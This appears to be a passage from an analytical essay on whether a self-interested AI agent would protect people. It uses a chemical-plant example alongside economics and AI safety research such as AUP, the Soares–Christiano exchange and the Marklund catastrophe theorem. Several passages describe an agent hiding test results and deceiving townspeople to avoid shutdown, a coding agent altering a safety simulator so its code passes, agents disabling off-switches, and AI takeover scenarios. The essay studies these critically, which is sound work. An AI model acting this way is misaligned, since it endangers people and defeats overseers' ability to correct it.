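Even an agent that isn't pessimistic may hold back from an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop a natural area when nobody is sure what it will be worth. Keeping the area leaves people free to develop it later, but developing it is permanent. This gives waiting an extra value, now usually called option value or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

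Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Let A be what the preserved land turns out to be worth in the second period and B what the developed land turns out to be worth. Someone who waits can learn both values and then choose the better, so they can expect to get E[max(A, B)], the average of the larger value. Someone who ignores the chance to learn would choose whichever has the higher average now, and expect only max(E[A], E[B]). The difference is the option value:

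E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose the chemical agent could clear a forest next to its plant. Clearing it now would add 10 days of production this year and 40 next year. If the agent waits, it will learn whether the forest contains an enzyme that would speed up its process. There is a 10 percent chance that the forest contains the enzyme. If it does, the forest is worth 300 days of production to the agent. If not, the agent can clear it next year and still get the 40 days.

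Clearing the forest now gives the agent 50 days. Waiting gives it 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40, or 66 days on average. If the agent ignored the chance to learn, it would expect only 40 days from waiting, because the forest's average value of 30 days is less than 40. The option value is therefore 26 days, which is enough to make the agent wait.

Suppose instead that the forest might contain a medicine worth the equivalent of 300 days to people and nothing to the agent. The agent would clear the forest next year whatever it learned, so the option value to the agent is zero. It gets 40 days by waiting and 50 by clearing now. The decision is as irreversible as before, and people have as much to learn, but the agent counts only the options it might want to use itself. As Fisher explains, postponing has value only because the decision maker expects to learn about future returns by waiting.

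An agent might still keep many things that people want, since it often won't know what will be useful to it. Early on, when it understands little about the world, this could make it reluctant to destroy anything complicated. The protection would fade as the agent learned more, and it would be weak wherever the agent could store a sample instead.

### Would an agent keep people in case they proved useful?

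Some writers on internet forums apply this reasoning to humanity. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would want to become more intelligent, and would do so by finding patterns in the world. A simulation could only work out the consequences of patterns the AI already knew. Real complexity is scarce in a mostly empty universe, and human civilisation is the richest known source. Even an AI that wanted only paper clips might someday face a rival that wanted screwdrivers, and something it had learned from people might help it win. The essay concludes that such an AI would leave people alone, because interfering with them would contaminate the data.

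A commenter asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy people would be the best source of complexity a superhuman mind could devise, when it might learn more from people in servitude or from organisms it had engineered. The essay's author replied that such interference would spoil the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. But this would show only that undisturbed people have *some* value as a source. The AI would also have to value them more than anything else it could do with the same land and energy.

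A related argument is that an AI would keep people because they are a clue to what alien civilisations might be like. Those aliens could be a threat for billions of years, so the AI would want to study its own origins. Critics answered that a single generation might supply more than enough data, and that AIs could learn from simulations, other species or other AIs. They added that an AI that wanted to study people would not necessarily give them good or long lives.

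Other writers suggest that an AI might treat people well because it can't rule out being judged. It might one day meet a powerful civilisation that punishes AIs for destroying their makers, or it might be living in a simulation that tests its behaviour. Extinction is irreversible, and keeping humanity alive could take a tiny share of the resources available to an AI that spreads through space. Treating people well is therefore a reasonable hedge if the AI considers such judges likely enough and expects them to care about its makers. But it might equally imagine judges who reward ruthlessness, although if it acted ruthlessly and was wrong, the mistake would be hard to undo. It might also think that faking evidence of human wellbeing would take fewer resources than actually looking after people.

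These arguments mostly concern whether an AI would exterminate people on purpose. Its caution about accidents would depend mainly on how much it would lose by keeping only a sample of humanity. Suppose everything it might learn from humanity is worth 1,000 days of production, and detailed records, stored DNA and a small colony would preserve 99 percent of that value. If a plague killed everyone outside the colony, the AI would lose only 10 days of production. With the figures used for the plant, it would take no precautions against the plague.

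The argument from undisturbed complexity is somewhat stronger, since a colony of a few thousand people can't reproduce the workings of a world economy. An AI that valued those workings might try not to disrupt them. But it could do without any particular town, and it might learn a lot from watching how people coped with a disaster.

### Designing caution in

If self-interest gives an agent too little general caution, designers might try to make caution one of its basic traits. In his blog post *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would take seriously the chance that someone who disagreed with it was right, even someone much less knowledgeable. A cautious AI would take a small step, wait to see what happened and how others reacted, and then reassess. A multilateral AI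 would seek the approval of people, and of AIs with different goals, before it acted.

Schwitzgebel worries that standard approaches to decision-making effectively make everyone "a decider for the world". If one actor can bring about an outcome alone, a single dissenter can impose it even when 99 percent of the others think it would be worse. He therefore wants an AI to refrain from many disruptive actions that it believes are for the best.

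One precedent Schwitzgebel gives is Edmund Burke, who responded to the French Revolution by arguing that sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel thinks this would remain true for superintelligent AIs, so greater intelligence would not end unforeseen harm. One such AI might have to carry out all of another's reasoning to predict what it would do, which could be impossible in real time if each was using its full capacity to respond to the other.

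In the chemical plant example, the proposal would have the agent consult the town before starting the new process. Residents could ask about their wells, so the agent would no longer look only for dangers to itself. But it would have to treat their objections as a reason to stop. If it consulted them only because its designers required it, it might look for the easiest way to get their approval. Schwitzgebel's version rules out manipulation, but he doesn't explain how to train an AI to have these traits or check that it has them.

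Under Schwitzgebel's other precedent, philosophical Daoism, an AI would value the world's natural patterns and avoid intruding on them. He imagines it viewing people much as a nature lover views wild animals. A commenter worried that this attitude could lead the AI to preserve natural beauty against people's wishes or manage people without their knowledge, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Nature lovers also often let wild animals starve. An AI with the same attitude might avoid poisoning the town itself but do nothing if the town's water became unsafe for another reason.

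## When does an agent's care for itself put people at greater risk?

An agent that looks only for dangers to itself may leave people unprotected, and some of its precautions could also put them in more danger.

### Shielding in place of prevention

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished making a possible loss less likely from making it smaller. A homeowner who replaces old wiring makes a fire less likely, which also protects the house next door. Keeping valuables in a fireproof safe reduces only the homeowner's own loss, and it gives the homeowner less reason to replace the wiring.

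In the accident model, the wiring corresponds to care and the safe to shielding. Suppose the agent at the chemical plant can put its processors in a casing that would halve the damage from corrosive vapour. It would then lose 500 days of production in an accident instead of 1,000, so it would test for 3.9 days instead of 4.6. The probability of an accident would double from 0.001 to 0.002, and the expected human loss would rise from 999 to 1,998.

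With the casing, an accident would do the agent half as much damage but be twice as likely, so the agent's own expected loss from an accident stays at one day. It gains only the 0.7 days of testing it no longer does. It would therefore install the casing if that took less than 0.7 days of production, even though this would add almost 1,000 days to the town's expected loss. With the formula used for the plant, any shield has the same kind of effect as long as the agent still does some testing. For example, a shield that divides the agent's stake by ten multiplies the risk to the town by ten.

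Buying insurance can go together with doing more to prevent the loss, a surprising result of Ehrlich and Becker's that Courbage (2001) notes in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. This can happen if the insurer charges careful customers less. But a casing offers no such reward, because it takes the same effort to build however careful the agent is.

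### What heavy cars do to other people

Some shields also injure people directly. A heavy car protects its occupants in a crash, but it hits the other car harder.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured this effect using police reports from eight American states. They used identification numbers to look up the weights of 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, and had the other details they needed for 2.8 million of them. They estimated that an extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) in the striking vehicle raised the risk of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent, after allowing for the struck vehicle's own weight, the drivers' age and sex, seat belts, the weather, the time of day and the city. In the published article, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) give a range of 40 to 50 percent.

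The effect of weight seems to be real, and not a result of aggressive drivers preferring heavy vehicles. If aggressive drivers did prefer them, crashes between two heavy vehicles should be much deadlier than crashes between two light ones. But when the two vehicles weighed nearly the same, heavy pairs were no deadlier than light pairs. Anderson and Auffhammer also looked at car models that gained weight in a redesign, and at cars carrying extra passengers, who add weight without changing the car. These comparisons gave increases of 58 and 46 percent per 1,000 pounds.

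In one version of Anderson and Auffhammer's estimates, an extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight lowered the risk of a death inside the heavier vehicle by about 0.1 percentage points and raised it in the other vehicle by about the same amount. The estimate for the heavier vehicle's own occupants is less reliable, but together the figures suggest that much of the safety a buyer gains is matched by added risk to other people. Anderson and Auffhammer call this an "arms race" because every driver has a reason to buy a heavier vehicle.

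The 47 percent applies only once a crash has happened, so it doesn't measure whether drivers who feel protected take less care. Anderson and Auffhammer cite weaker evidence on that question from a 1984 study, which found that 4,000-pound vehicles had 39 percent more accidents than 2,000-pound ones, after allowing for the driver's age. Drivers of heavy vehicles may take more risks because they feel safe. But heavy vehicles also need longer to stop, and careless drivers may be more likely to choose them.

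More recent American figures show that extra weight doesn't always harm others much. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025) reports that adding 500 pounds to cars of below-average weight prevented 17 driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year and added at most about one death in the cars they hit. For pickup trucks heavier than the 4,000-pound average, the same addition prevented about one driver death at most and added seven in the other cars.

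Manufacturers have also made heavy vehicles less dangerous to others without making them light. From 2009, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped to arrange, they changed the fronts of SUVs and pickups to line up with the parts of a car that absorb a crash. They also strengthened cars and added side airbags. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference was 20 percent. An agent that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to make a change like the new fronts, which mostly help whoever is outside the vehicle. If the agent at the plant built a blast wall around its processors, it wouldn't check whether the wall would direct an explosion towards the town.

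### Moving the danger somewhere else

The agent could also move the dangerous new process to a site 300 kilometres from its processors, beside another town of the same size. The same number of people would be at risk, but an accident would set the agent back by only 10 days of production, as it would if the agent had a backup copy. The agent would therefore stop testing.

An agent indifferent to people wouldn't look for a site near them, and most land has few people on it. If it moved the process to a desert, everyone might be safer. But factories need water, roads and power lines, which are usually near towns, and the agent wouldn't build even a slightly longer pipeline to put the factory farther from a town.

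An agent can also postpone a danger. If its plans run for fifty years, it has reason to store toxic waste in drums that last fifty years, but no reason to use drums that last longer.

Some dangers shift from one target to another because someone directs them. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, modelled terrorists who divide fixed resources among several targets, putting them where they most improve the chances of success. If one target hires guards, attacking it becomes less productive, so the terrorists shift resources to the others. Each target ignores this effect on the rest, so together they spend more on guards than is best for the group.

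Criminal hackers might respond to an AI agent in the same way. If the agent made its own computers very hard to break into, the hackers might attack the local hospital instead. The model applies to attacks and not to accidents, because a chemical leak is no more likely to harm one person when another is better protected. Lakdawalla and Zanjani draw a similar contrast between terrorism and natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes.

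Their example of a cautious soldier is closer to what could happen in an accident. A soldier has good reason to avoid being killed, but an army of cautious soldiers may lose the war. Suppose a fire breaks out at the plant, and the only way to stop it is to send in a valuable robot that will probably burn. A cautious agent might keep the robot out and let the fire spread to the town. An agent more reckless with its equipment might send the robot in to save the day's production, which would also save the town.

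### Using up people's margin of safety

People rely on reserves that sit unused most of the time, such as spare generators, empty hospital beds and stored grain. An agent that needed the same electricity, buildings or land could use up these reserves without causing an accident itself, and people would then be less able to survive the next accident.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when an AI's goal includes only some of the things people value.

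1. The world has L features that people value, and people always prefer more of each.
2. All the features draw on shared resources. Once these are fully in use, more of one feature means less of another.
3. Each feature has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
4. People give a robot a goal that counts only some of the features, and the robot always prefers more of those.
5. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the end, does as well by its own goal as the shared resources allow.

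The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's goal will be at its minimum. If such a feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources for something in its goal, and it would do so however small the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. Each of the four has a score, and people's total benefit is the sum of the scores. The squares of the scores can total at most 100. The designers give the system a goal that counts only revenue and engagement, because wellbeing is very hard to measure.

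Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and variety and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the two features in its goal, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four are at 5. Everyone would be pleased if the system stopped there, but it continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to about 14.

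This theorem doesn't prove that the outcome will be terrible, because the minimum might be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which it will be. The robot will eventually push people below any given level of benefit, however low, if a feature missing from its goal can fall far enough and if changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or bad for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the last condition as a requirement that the set of possible and good enough states be "compact". This holds, for example, if using more resources on any one feature does people less and less good, given some further technical assumptions.

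The theorems don't apply to a robot that is satisfied once it has enough, or to one whose goal people keep revising. A feature could also survive if it used none of the resources the robot wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit if the robot leaves the features missing from its goal unchanged, or if people revise the goal often enough and the robot doesn't waste resources. The second remedy requires the robot to let people make those revisions, and a misaligned agent might well interfere.

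The objective of an agent that produces chemicals doesn't include the reserves people keep for emergencies. The agent would have some reason to keep a spare generator that also powered its own processors, but no reason to keep hospital beds empty. It would also want its own reserves, which it could take from the stock people rely on.

Suppose a fire in the server building would threaten only the agent, and the agent can make a fire less likely by taking equipment from the town. If the agent bore the whole burden of each unit of care, it would take 4.6 units, as before. If the town bore 99 percent of the burden, the agent would take twice as much care, 9.2 units, and the town would supply about 9.1 of them. The town would then have less equipment for its own emergencies. This could happen only if the agent could take the equipment without paying for it in full. In an ordinary market it would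 bear the whole burden, although a rich agent could still outbid a hospital for the last generator.

### When people are one of the dangers

People can interrupt an agent's plans by switching it off, changing its goal or building a rival. An agent that guards against everything that threatens its goals would therefore have reason to guard against people too, by hiding what it was doing or making it harder for them to intervene. Experiments can test whether present AI systems behave this way under threat of shutdown. The same reasoning also applies to how an agent would treat accidents.

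If the groundwater test took no time or resources, an indifferent agent had no reason to run it or to avoid it. If people might close the plant because of the result, the agent has a reason to avoid the test. Suppose the test has a 10 percent chance of finding poison, and there is then a 50 percent chance that the town learns of the result and closes the plant, which would lose the agent 1,000 days of production. If nobody would otherwise notice the poison, running the test reduces the agent's expected production by 50 days. If the agent learned of the poison anyway, it would have reason to keep quiet, and residents would go on drinking the water.

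But the same fear can make the agent more careful. Suppose the townspeople test their own wells and would detect half of all leaks in time to close the plant. The agent had no stake in the groundwater before, but now it has a stake of 500 days. If it can test the process in secret, it tests for 3.9 days and cuts the chance of poisoning the town from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. The town's power to close the plant works much like a court's power to make a factory owner pay for harm.

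This protection lasts only as long as the town can find leaks and act on them. The agent loses 4.9 days of production to testing and the remaining risk of closure, so it would give up as much as that to escape the town's scrutiny altogether. If deceiving the town takes less production than that, the agent will do so instead of preventing the leak.

### Can competence cause a catastrophe without a blunder?

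An agent can use up a town's reserves or hide a leak without making a mistake by its own standards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about such harm. It studies agents with "consequentialist" goals, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the plan that scores best by a fixed goal, which only approximates what people want.

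Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorant agent. The first has no information about the world or about people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is highly capable but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, and it might rearrange the world into something people could not live in. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome that is worse for people than some threshold between these two results.

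To avoid catastrophe, the agent's goal must contain a certain amount of information about what people want. Writing this amount as I, the theorem is

I ≥ D / α.

Here D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other term, α, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. If most outcomes are unattainable, α is tiny, and the designers have to specify a huge number of safe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that writes and runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

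In their example of a catastrophe, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its goal is to have few outages and pass regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because sensors detect a problem and shut part of the grid down to protect it, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of outages falls, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely because the agent has removed a safety margin that its goal didn't include.

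Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, not incompetence. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited abilities can do better for people than one that acts without any information. But the result doesn't show that blunders are harmless, because they assume that uninformed behaviour is fairly safe. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that can't stand up or a coding agent whose changes would be rejected, but much less so for an agent that already controls the valves of a chemical plant, because opening them at random could kill people.

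The model also leaves out accidents caused by the agent's ignorance, since its agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is. The agent can still take a small risk of disaster and be unlucky, as might happen with the blackout. So the theorem supports one part of the reply to the reassuring argument, namely that an agent can know everything it needs to and still do terrible harm, but it doesn't show how often a less knowledgeable agent would poison a town by mistake.

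The main theorem also makes the strong assumption that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and they argue that the agent would still need an enormous amount of information. But people's wishes are related in many other ways. Someone who doesn't want lead in their water probably doesn't want it in their food either, and an AI that had learned such patterns might need much less information than the theorem suggests.

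### When self-protection makes everyone safer

Any precaution that stops a shared harm at its source protects people too, as the test for corrosive vapour does. If the agent finds a flaw in software that the hospital also uses and gets the maker to fix it, the hospital benefits.

Protection can even discourage attacks on others. Lakdawalla and Zanjani cite research by Ayres and Levitt on Lojack, a hidden device that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so they appear to steal fewer cars overall, which also benefits owners without the device. A visible lock might only lead a thief to steal a different car.

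An agent would either prevent an accident or shield itself from it, whichever left it with more production. Early on, it may be able to run in only one building, so prevention might be its only option. But shielding has an advantage when there are many dangers, because one backup in another city protects the agent from corrosive vapour, faulty pumps and electrical fires, while prevention requires it to look for each of them separately.

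Suppose the plant has twenty dangers like the original vapour. Without a backup, the agent would expect to lose about 112 days of production to precautions and the remaining risk. With a backup that reduced its stake in each accident to 10 days, it would take no precautions and expect to lose 20 days. It would therefore sacrifice up to 92 days of production for the backup, compared with 4.6 days if the vapour were the only danger.

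## Would a slight or substitute concern for people close the gap?

An agent with a backup in another city has little to lose in most accidents, so self-interest gives it little reason to prevent them. But a real AI might care slightly about people, or its designers might make it care about a substitute that is easier to specify and is usually harmed when people are.

### How much would an AI give up by sparing people?

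In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, argued that a truly indifferent one would kill everyone. It could burn living things for energy to reach its goals a little faster. The sun contains far more energy, but the AI could use both, and it would harvest anything that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Even if it left living things alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to capture the light. Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, and that killing them would probably be easier than guarding against this.

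Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed that killing people would give it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. He considered industrial byproducts ruining the climate a much more plausible danger than the AI enclosing the sun. But he thought keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually reach.

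With so little at stake for the AI, even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He knew of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

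Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs, where a lead of a few days might give one of them a much larger share of the resources. A weaker AI might also kill many people while taking control, and an impatient one might not accept the delay that sparing people would cause.

Soares answered that the post was only about an utterly indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but it might then replace them with a version it preferred. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals.

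MIRI later developed this reply. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that giving an AI some human values is very different from giving it all of them at a low weight. Even if an AI slightly preferred "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort this one, and it could interpret the phrase in many ways. It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the preference would survive once the AI began to modify itself.

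*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about survival. It suggests that AIs trained on human writing might value humanity about as much as people would value an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people would save from extinction if doing so were safe and took negligible resources. Humanity would then survive with a tiny share of the universe and no power over the rest. One commenter called this balance very fragile, because humanity would die out if the AIs valued it even slightly less than another use of the same resources.

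Christiano is probably right that nobody can be confident an AI would have exactly zero concern for people. But the MIRI objection is also reasonable, because an AI could care slightly about many things that resemble human welfare, and only some of them would lead it to protect anyone. Marklund and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that a capable agent's goal must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. Their theorem supports the objection to the extent that those assumptions hold. None of these writers measured how much an AI would care.

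### What slight concern does about unforeseen harm

The exchange was mostly about harms that an AI would know about. To prevent an accident, an agent has to care enough to look for the danger.

The agent at the chemical plant has no stake in the groundwater, so if it gives people's losses, L_H, a weight of w, it counts only wL_H. The table uses the earlier figures, with L_H at 999,000 days of production.

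| Weight on people's losses (w) | Loss the agent counts, in days | Days of testing | Probability of the accident | Expected human loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,000 | 11.5 | 0.000001 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 99,900 | 9.2 | 0.00001 | about 10 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4.6 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9 | 2.3 | 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 0.00001 or less | 10 or less | 0 | 0.1 | 99,900 |

A weight of one in a thousand removes 99 percent of the expected human loss, as much as the agent's fear for its own processors did in the case of the corrosive vapour. It also makes the agent respond to the number of people in danger. If the town were ten times as large, the agent would test for another 2.3 days, as would someone who counted the town's losses in full. If the agent tests at all, it stops when the probability reaches 1/(kwL_H), so the expected human loss is 1/(kw) whatever the size of the town.

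With a weight of one in a billion, the agent counts poisoning the whole town as a loss of about a minute and a half of production, so it does no testing.

Such a tiny weight could still matter in a disaster that threatened everyone. If the town has 10,000 people, each person's loss is about 100 days, and the loss of all 8 billion people is about 800 billion days. An agent with a weight of one in a billion would count this as 800 days and spend 4.4 days on care, which would cut the probability from 10 percent to about 1 in 800. Christiano's point therefore also applies to accidents that could kill everyone, though the expected number of deaths would still be 10 million.

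### Why sparing people can be cheap when searching is not

An agent that spares people from a known harm gives something up once and knows the result, but if it searches for unknown harms, it may have to test for many dangers, most of which don't exist.

Suppose the agent gives the town's losses a weight of 0.0001, so it counts the poisoning of the town as a loss of about 100 days of production. If it knows that solvent will reach the wells and that a filter would prevent this, it will give up five days of production to install the filter. Now suppose the new process might release any of 1,000 poisons, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the wells and each needing its own day-long test. One test would reduce the agent's expected loss by only about 0.01 days, so it runs none of them and leaves the town with almost a 10 percent chance of being poisoned. Someone who counted the town's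 loss in full would run all 1,000 tests, because each would reduce the expected loss by about 100 days.

Broader tests would change this. If the agent could keep live fish in the wastewater for a day and detect nine in ten of the poisons, this single test would reduce the loss the agent counts by about 8.6 days. The agent would run it, and the risk to the town would fall to about 1 percent. People could therefore get much more protection from a slightly caring AI by inventing quick tests for harm to living things.

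Competition between AIs would have the opposite effect. Even an agent with a weight of 0.001 would do no testing if each day of it let a rival get so far ahead that the agent lost the equivalent of 100 days of production. Christiano has a similar worry about AIs at war, but here the harm would be accidental.

The agent might also care about the wrong thing, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. An agent that slightly valued the continued existence of humanity would take some care to avoid a plague that could kill everyone. But it would have no reason to test one town's groundwater, because humanity would survive if the town were poisoned.

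### Using the agent's own options as a substitute

If designers can't make an AI care about people in the right way, they might be able to make it preserve its own options. Turner (2022) proposed this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* as a way to discourage side effects that nobody has listed. Many side effects change what the AI could do if someone gave it a different goal, so designers could penalise those changes instead of trying to list every side effect. Turner calls this method attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

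The designers give the agent its main reward, R, and a set of auxiliary goals, R_1 to R_N, which they can choose at random. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals. It only tracks how well it could achieve them. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward it could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. Q_i(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it did nothing for that step. The penalty adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

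Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward for each action is then

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the choice of units doesn't affect the result. A higher λ makes the agent more conservative.

A robot might earn 1 point for crossing a room by the shortest route, which would break a vase, or 0.9 points for walking round it. Its auxiliary goals are to fill the vase, put the vase on a shelf, open a window and reach the door. If it did nothing now, it could later earn 10 points on any one of these goals, and adding the four values gives a scale of 40. Breaking the vase makes the first two goals impossible, so the penalty is 20. With λ at 0.67, Turner's default setting, the short route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 20/40, or about 0.67 points. The long route barely changes what the robot can do and is still worth almost 0.9,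 so the robot walks round the vase.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its off-switch can pursue every auxiliary goal for longer, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Comparing the room at each step with how it would be if the robot did nothing also matters. If designers compared the room with its starting state instead, the robot would have reason to stop people from changing anything. If they compared it with a world in which the robot had never acted, the robot might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

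Turner tested these choices in five tiny grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of them. It wedged a crate in a corner in one, bumped into a person in another and disabled its off-switch in the third. An AUP agent that could plan several steps ahead passed all five tests. Removing the planning, the penalty on gains or the step-by-step comparison made the agent fail at least one test. As few as five random auxiliary goals could be enough.

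Turner then used a harder test called SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells, and Turner measured how much it disturbed green cells that the reward ignored. AUP used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. Across four tasks, the AUP agent caused between 28 percent and about 75 percent as many side effects as the same kind of agent without the penalty. In the task where new cells kept appearing by chance, it caused 39 percent as many and earned 11 percent more reward. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state limited side effects well in static worlds, but an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward in this changing one. When Turner raised λ far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

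Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the idea to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that AUP requires calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. They replace the agent's abilities with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, so the protection depends on what the overseers notice. They also raise or lower λ according to how often harm occurs.

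### Harms that leave the agent's options unchanged

AUP protects people when what hurts them also changes what the agent can do. It protected the person in Turner's grid world because the random auxiliary goals covered every state of that world, including the states in which the person was still there. Auxiliary goals could not cover every state of a real town.

At the chemical plant, designers might choose auxiliary goals such as making other chemicals, repairing machines and shipping goods. The agent would then face a large penalty for releasing corrosive vapour, which would ruin its ability to do any of these, but no penalty for letting solvent into the groundwater, which would leave that ability unchanged. The method therefore leaves much of the gap it was meant to close between shared and human-only harms.

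The designers could add supplying clean drinking water to the list. But suppose the agent owns an industrial purifier and could make the poisoned water safe with 2 percent more effort. Its ability to supply clean water would fall by about 2 percent, while a family with only a kitchen tap would have nothing safe to drink. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also points out that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. The agent likewise counted only its own options when it considered the forest's option value.

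The agent calculates the penalty from what it already knows, so the penalty also misses harm the agent doesn't foresee. In the grid worlds, the agent learned how its actions affected the auxiliary goals by exploring at random for 4,000 rounds, breaking things as it went. An agent can't safely learn about groundwater this way, because it would poison the town repeatedly. If it doesn't know that the solvent can reach the wells, the penalty will be zero even if clean water is on the list.

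The penalty on gains might still help indirectly, because an agent that avoided large increases in its own abilities would probably build fewer and smaller plants, and so have fewer and smaller accidents. But this would work only if the agent were pursuing the reward that includes the penalty. Turner describes a scenario in which agents rewarded for completing tasks learn to value survival and resources for their own sake, and such an agent might treat the penalty as an obstacle.

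### Counting other people's futures

The agent of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, which left with the only key when it gave others no weight, came from a study of agents that consider what others will be able to do and how well they will fare. When the agent finishes its task, it earns

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, s′ is the state it leaves the world in, and γ is the discount factor. Each V measures how well somebody could expect to do from that state onwards. The agent needs to know only how probable each V is, written P(V), not who the others are or what they want. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. When α₁ is 1, α₂ plays the same role as w.

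In the experiment with the key, the first agent did the second an easy and obvious favor even when it gave the second agent little weight (α₂). When both agents worked at the same time, the first agent returned the key once α₂ exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011, and the total score rose from −147 to −58. Once α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second and left the total unchanged. In a version where the agents took turns, a high enough weight led the first agent to carry extra wood to the factory for the second, though this was at least as much trouble for the first agent as it would have been for the second.

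Concern for one person can also burden another. In a different grid world, the quickest way to an exit ran through somebody's garden. An agent that gave the gardener no weight walked through it, and one that gave the gardener a weight of 1 walked around it. An agent with a weight of 10 gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

At the plant, this approach would count poisoned wells as a harm even if the agent's own abilities stayed the same. It would also give the agent a reason to run the groundwater test, because a risk of poisoning the wells lowers what residents can expect. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant that considers only the worst-off person, which might lead the agent to check the wells nearest the plant first.

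The approach needs realistic estimates of what other people want and can do, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how an agent would get these estimates. They also note that different people's gains and losses may be on very different scales, and that someone could set a caring coefficient to make an agent harm others on purpose.

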